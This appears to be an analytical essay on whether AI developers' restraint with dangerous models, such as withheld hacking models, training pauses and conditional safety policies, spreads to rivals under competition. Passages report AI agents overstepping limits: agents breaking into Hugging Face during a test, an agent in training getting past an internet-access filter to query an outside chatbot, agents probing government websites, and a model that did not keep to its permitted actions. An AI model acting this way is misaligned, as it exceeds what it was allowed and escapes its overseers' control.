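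Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described a licence that made users responsible for legal and ethical use, and a classifier, included by default, that removed some images but that users could readily adjust. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images, told KQED that Stable Diffusion had "zero guardrails" and that he and his colleagues had a copy running within an hour. His description was unfair because Stability AI had shipped these safeguards, but they made little difference to anyone intent on misuse.

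OpenAI dropped DALL-E's waiting list on 28 September, 37 days after the open release. It credited stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), and did not mention competitors. The timing suggests that competition may have mattered, but DALL-E already had 1.5 million users, and OpenAI would probably have opened it to everyone soon anyway.

OpenAI kept its content rules after Stable Diffusion's release. DALL-E still refused to draw a realistic picture of President Biden, while Midjourney and Stable Diffusion lacked the same filters, SiliconANGLE (2022) reported. OpenAI significantly relaxed its image rules in March 2025. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, described a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise focus on preventing real harm. Willison (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*,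 observed that one lab's values no longer seemed to be imposed on everyone, because a growing number of developers around the world were building models. The change came two and a half years after Stable Diffusion's release, so that release can't have been the immediate cause.

OpenAI and Google kept their image models closed, but their example did not prevent the risk of non-consensual sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues attributed to open image models in early 2024. Stability AI was building its business on openness, so it had little reason to follow them. In 2019, by contrast, several of the people able to copy GPT-2 were researchers who shared OpenAI's worry or were willing to discuss it.

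### OpenAI's restricted hacking models in 2026

GPT-5.5-Cyber is the clearest apparent case of a rival following Anthropic, but OpenAI had begun giving defenders special access before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026, two months before the Mythos announcement, and offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to approved defenders on 7 May, a month after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Under the programme, individuals could verify their identity to meet fewer refusals in security work, and a few organisations could get more permissive models. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI predicted that many developers, including makers of open-weight models, would soon offer strong hacking capabilities, and said it wanted defenders to get its best tools first. Anthropic gave much the same reason for Project Glasswing.

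OpenAI expanded the programme a week after the Mythos announcement. It introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work, and planned to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have hurried to respond, but it did not adopt Anthropic's method of choosing a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI preferred identity checks and other objective criteria, which it hoped to automate.

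OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the May release's three levels of access with a published software flaw. When a user asked for a working demonstration of an attack, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, though it might offer a tool for detecting the flaw. An approved defender using GPT-5.5 got the demonstration. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber would also attack a live system, as professional testers do with the owner's permission.

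OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, which it had released to the public two weeks earlier. It relied on safeguards to stop ordinary customers from using abilities the public model already had. Anthropic was more restrictive at the time, withholding Mythos Preview from the public entirely. A month later it moved to an arrangement similar to OpenAI's, with Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for approved defenders. Adopting a similar practice a few weeks after a competitor is therefore not proof of influence, since by that standard OpenAI influenced Anthropic as much as Anthropic influenced OpenAI.

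The two companies also faced the same danger at about the same time. Anthropic estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a model with comparable hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, so the model must have been nearly ready by then, and OpenAI's own tests would have shown what it could do.

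Government pressure is another shared cause of developers' restraint. Around the end of April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, so the US government was helping to sustain even Anthropic's restraint. OpenAI said talks with federal and state security officials had informed its approach to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Decoder reported at the time that the White House was considering regulating such releases.

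When OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, it said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. It had told the government who the partners were, and it planned a general release within weeks. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* described the partners as government-approved. An outsider who knew only the dates might have credited Anthropic's example for that limit too.

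There is little sign that reputational pressure influenced OpenAI. On 22 June it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which then scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), the release met far less political resistance than Anthropic's had. OpenAI had also presented wider access as the fairer policy, which put some pressure on Anthropic to loosen its limits. Anthropic's announcement probably affected when OpenAI expanded its programme more than whether it had one.

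### Pledges and refusals in September 2026

OpenAI went further on 1 September, when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, its first model to reach that level, and limited the full capability to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The version it released more widely refuses advanced hacking requests.

Anthropic's two-version arrangement was a precedent for this, but OpenAI had strong reasons of its own. The levels come from its Preparedness Framework, which it has used since 2023. In July, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. After that accident, OpenAI would probably have restricted its next model even if no competitor had done so.

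Google's Gemini 4 Argon is harder to classify. Google restricted access when it announced the model on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). The restriction counts as following only if Google imposed it for safety reasons and would otherwise have released the model more widely. The date alone doesn't establish this, because Google may have been staging an ordinary launch, as Perplexity did with Comet.

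The evidence that others follow is better for a pledge about outside evaluators. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for embedded third-party evaluators (outsiders who assess models from inside the company), industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

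Altman was replying to a specific proposal from Amodei, so a common cause is a less likely explanation here than it was for GPT-5.5-Cyber. But OpenAI had recently faced outside scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack, on which two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published reports in late August. That incident may have made Altman more willing to agree to the proposal. The value of the pledge will depend on who picks the evaluators, which models they can examine before release, and whether they can publish criticism without the company's approval.

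Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected the coordination that Amodei wanted. Three days after Amodei's essay, he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Under his approach, each company would decide for itself when a delay was worthwhile, and its competitors could not rely on it to delay.

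Open-weight developers offered the least support. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer as an open-weight model, and Zuckerberg urged lower barriers to such models in the United States. Z.ai did use something like gated access for GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. It may have copied the approach from Anthropic or OpenAI or chosen it independently, but either way defenders gained only about two weeks.

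### How far laws and agreements spread these practices

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would engage with the government before releasing powerful models widely, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The order also gave priority to prosecuting people who use AI in cyberattacks. It was a change of direction for an administration that had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day and usually opposed anything that might slow the industry (Mondaq, 2026).

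Mondaq said the catalyst was models that could find and exploit serious software flaws, including Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The law firm A&O Shearman similarly wrote that the announcements of these two models had reshaped the administration's approach by highlighting the danger. Anthropic's warning therefore seems to have helped put the subject on the agenda, but this doesn't show that Anthropic needed to withhold the model. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone with the same test results, officials would have had at least as much reason to act. Withholding it may have let them act before an attack, which is a real benefit, though hard to measure.

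The order also left developers free to release their models. On the day Trump signed it, Anthropic announced it would expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200.

Later that month the government used export controls against Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's comparable hacking model went ahead. Axios could not establish why, but mentioned reports of personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that the dispute might hinder the cooperation the executive order had called for. A voluntary system depends on developers telling officials about dangerous models early. If developers conclude from Anthropic's example that candour brings restrictions that rivals escape, they could disclose less.

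State law has done more to extend a voluntary practice to other developers. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework for testing models for severe dangers and deciding what safeguards they need. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework and to report critical safety incidents. This is close to the template route, because the law made a voluntary practice mandatory. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

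These laws mainly require disclosure. A developer can comply with California's law and still release a model like Mythos to everyone, provided it follows its own framework and publishes what the law requires. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But withdrawing an open-weight model does little once people have downloaded it.

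The laws also don't cover most of the voice-cloning market. The main duties in California's law apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and the risks it covers involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A scam that uses a cloned voice to get $5,000 from a grandparent falls far below those harm thresholds, as does a hijacked browser agent that forwards one person's mailbox. The federal rule on AI-voiced calls covers some voice cloning, but it was a response to the Biden robocall, not to OpenAI's restraint.

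On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord to "self-police" through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The external auditor resembles the evaluators Amodei had proposed 17 days earlier, and Meta signed two weeks after Zuckerberg's remarks. The accord may therefore have spread part of Amodei's proposal to companies that had not made Anthropic's pledge.

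The agreement is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The main Chinese open-weight developers, including Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, did not sign it. Even if all six signatories kept their most dangerous hacking tools from the public, an attacker could still download Z.ai's GLM-5.3. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, but an audit doesn't oblige the company to hold a model back.

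### The charge that withholding is publicity

Since GPT-2, critics have accused developers of withholding models to get attention. In 2019, many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was deliberately creating hype, and complained that its secrecy made the work harder to replicate and check, according to CSET. People working on AI policy were mostly positive because they appreciated the attempt to develop norms, even if GPT-2 itself wasn't especially risky. Peter Swire and Bruce Schneier repeated the charge in 2026, when each described the Mythos announcement as good public relations.

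The charge that such warnings are marketing is plausible because calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises its power, and outsiders can't easily test a product they don't have. False alarms could also lead rivals and lawmakers to dismiss later warnings as marketing and pay less attention to them.

Publicity is hard to avoid, though, if the purpose is to influence others. Other developers and lawmakers can't follow an example they haven't heard of, and banks and software maintainers can't prepare for a capability they don't know about. OpenAI's June update to GPT-5.5-Cyber shows that a company can restrict a strong hacking model with little publicity. A quiet restriction may be enough to keep the model from attackers, but it does less to warn others.

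Independent testing is a better way to judge a developer's warning than guessing at its motives. OpenAI let four research organisations study the full GPT-2 before its release, and their results suggested that it was only slightly more persuasive than the version already public. AISI's tests supported Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have welcomed the attention, but the capability was real. The accusation that Anthropic was seeking publicity is more convincing when applied to its count of software flaws, because outsiders still couldn't check most of them in November.

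## Whether restraint survives competition

A developer that withholds a capability that its rivals ship risks losing customers, staff and its technical lead. If it loses enough, it may release the capability too, before software maintainers or lawmakers have had time to act.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

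Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But if it would have won anyway, it has made its own AI more dangerous for no benefit, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), so teams choose that level, or total safety (s = 1) if that number is above 1. With twice as many teams, each is half as likely to win and has half as much to lose by lowering its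 safety, so the safety level halves.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved versions in which each team knows its own capability or everyone's. The table shows the probability of disaster from their formulas for an example with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
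| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Disaster is more likely with five teams than with two, and more likely when teams know more about capabilities. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The leader cuts its precautions to stay in front when a rival is close behind, and can take more as its lead grows.

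Both patterns have exceptions. If µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. When µ and enmity are both low, the race can also be safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

AI developers publish benchmark scores and outside testers compare their systems, so the real race is probably closest to the full-information version of the model. But in the model, only the first system matters. That is wrong for hacking tools and voice cloning, because a careless product can do harm even if it is released second.

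The formulas also show that one team dropping out lowers the risk from 67% to 61% when there are five teams, full information and enmity of 1. The risk falls because all the teams are equally willing to cut safety. If the team that left was unusually careful, the race could get more dangerous. Staying in the race to make it safer therefore works only if the developer is in fact more careful than the others, which most developers probably believe about themselves.

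### When cooperation pays

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make it easier for developers to be careful together. Each developer trusts the others to be careful (high trust) and gains a lot if all of them are (shared upside). Each developer loses little if it alone is careful (low exposure) and gains little by being careless while the others are careful (low advantage). Everyone loses a lot if nobody is careful (shared downside).

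A made-up example with two developers shows how these conditions interact. If both are careful, each gets 10, and if neither is, each gets 4. If only one is careful, it gets 2 and the careless one gets 8. A developer that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p expects 10p + 2(1 − p) from being careful and 8p + 4(1 − p) from being careless. Being careful is the better choice if p is above one half. If loyal customers raise what a developer gets from being careful alone from 2 to 3, being careful is better once p is above one third.

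Trust isn't always enough. If the payoff for being careless against a careful rival were 12 instead of 8, a developer would do better by being careless whatever it expected its rival to do. Care would then be worthwhile only if something changed the payoffs, such as a fine or the loss of customers.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommended correcting mistaken beliefs that make developers less willing to cooperate, including the belief that their interests conflict more than they do. In the racing model, learning that a rival is nearly as capable makes a developer hurry. The recommendation is compatible with this, because learning that the rival is taking precautions gives the developer less reason to hurry.

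### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made parts of their safety policies conditional on what other developers do. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework*, which is its policy for severe dangers. It wrote in the announcement that if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", it "may adjust" its own requirements. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

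Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it. The condition about overall risk tests marginal risk, so it could be strict or lenient. OpenAI could argue that its own release adds little risk once a rival's unguarded model is available. But a company with far more users than the rival might add a lot of harm even with better safeguards.

OpenAI has since published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. It had dissolved the preparedness team in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The 2025 clause about rivals may therefore be changed or dropped.

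In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic replaced that pledge with three narrower commitments in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February 2026.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
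|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
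| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment resembles the racing model with full information, in which a leader is only as careful as its lead allows. None of the three commitments requires a delay when one careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut safety is greatest.

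The three commitments also would not have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. "Highly capable" refers to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, and for now Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. On 2 April 2026, five days before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In version 3.4, effective 8 July, Anthropic kept the commitments and this clarification, and wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the commitments don't cover. Anthropic can therefore hold back without an obligation, but customers and rivals can't rely on it to do so.

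Anthropic said it made the change because total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

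Critics replied that a promise is worth little if it lapses under competition. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. They also asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. If every developer made its safeguards conditional on what competitors do, one careless company could release all the others from their obligations.

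OpenAI's wording partly answers this objection. If two developers each commit to staying more protective than a careless rival, they can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other without limit. But both can lower them almost to the level of a third developer that has made no promises. Anthropic has a different protection. If it relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

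Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the poorly guarded open-weight model released around the end of August 2026, arguably met the condition in OpenAI's clause. OpenAI still did not loosen its own limits, and on 1 September it restricted GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because its agents had attacked Hugging Face and preliminary tests suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. It had paused two weeks of deployment-focused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and much of its other work on Astra and hacking had to wait for tougher security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules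 post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The August pause therefore delayed OpenAI by only weeks.

A second pause followed later in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

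OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was permitted to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Limiting access to approved customers would not have removed the danger, because it came partly from the model's own behaviour.

Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access eight days later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That article is a hostile commentary and a weak source for the count.

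The September pause seems to have ended, at least in part. OpenAI had said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. In October it used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel for flaws, which suggests some work with tools had resumed. Help Net Security reported tests of a GPT-6.2 Astra in December, although OpenAI could have trained much of that model before the pause. At the end of November, People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* described the pause as a past decision but gave no end date for it.

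These pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable work while rivals continue. They are weaker evidence that it would pause as a precaution, because both followed accidents. OpenAI had to repair its containment before it could safely continue, and it was under public scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Before the second pause, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, but that agreement could be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Dario Amodei published his own case for coordination on 12 September, arguing that AI progress had to slow enough for safety work to keep up. He wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its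 export controls.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", because he argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology could bring great benefits. In his view, a slower pace shared among rivals would give safety researchers more time without letting a less careful developer take the lead.

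He also argued that competition can reward caution, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He said those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice after a few people told them this. This is his own account, and he gave no figures. The effect should be strongest for practices that are easy to copy. A company might publish more safety tests to win over an engineer, but it is less likely to give up several months of training to do so.

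Coordination also raises legal and political problems. Lawyers have warned that American courts could treat an agreement between leading developers to slow down as an illegal restriction of output, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Amodei suggested an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, thought this unnecessary and said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together on safety for several weeks. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, objected that the leading companies could use calls for coordination to protect their lead and write the rules for everyone else. President Trump objected that a slowdown would let China get ahead.

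On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, without waiting for an agreement, had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The research group METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, Anthropic gave up about as much progress in six weeks as it would have in twelve weeks in 2025.

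Freedom Bunker also reported that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei's delay is in tension with Anthropic's February argument against stopping alone, but a six-week delay might shorten a lead without ending it.

Hours later OpenAI proposed shared safety standards, so that developers taking more precautions would not fall behind. It said it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It suggested tracking progress with a common measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI published its own results, but outsiders can't verify them, and its chief scientist acknowledged that they are hard to compare between developers. In the racing model,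 publishing capabilities could make a close race more dangerous unless the developers also agreed on limits.

### What restraint cost

Anthropic kept growing while it withheld its best model, Mythos Preview, from the public. The company reports that its revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from over $30 billion in early April 2026 to over $47 billion in May.

That doesn't show that withholding the model cost Anthropic nothing, because nobody knows how much a release would have earned. If releasing Mythos would have raised the May figure to $50 billion, withholding it cost Anthropic revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year, even though sales were rising fast. Anthropic kept selling its other models, and demand for them may have been rising for unrelated reasons. Publicity about Mythos may also have attracted customers, which would have offset part of the lost revenue.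 If customers who wanted a stronger model signed long contracts with a competitor, some losses would appear only later.

The known direct costs were small by comparison. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using its models, about 0.3% of a year's revenue at the April rate, and credits cost a company less than their face value. Anthropic could also keep using Mythos for its own work, so withholding it did not slow research the way a training pause does.

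OpenAI acknowledged that its September pause hurt its competitive position but did not say by how much. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had temporarily halted a quarter of its production engineering projects, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI moved the engineers to securing its systems, so it gained security work in exchange for the product delays.

Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for its training delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, 11 days after they began trading, WPXI reported. One day's movement in a newly listed share can have many causes, and investors may have expected Congress to intervene or Anthropic's rivals to slow down too.

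Restraint has lasted longest where it probably lost the developer the least revenue. OpenAI was still limiting voice copying after more than two and a half years, although rivals sold it throughout. Voice copying is a minor product for a company that sells ChatGPT. Anthropic opened its browser agent to all paying customers after less than four months and released a model of Mythos's class after nine weeks. Commercial pressure may explain the difference, but Anthropic had also improved its safeguards in both cases, and temporary limits are meant to give developers time to do that.
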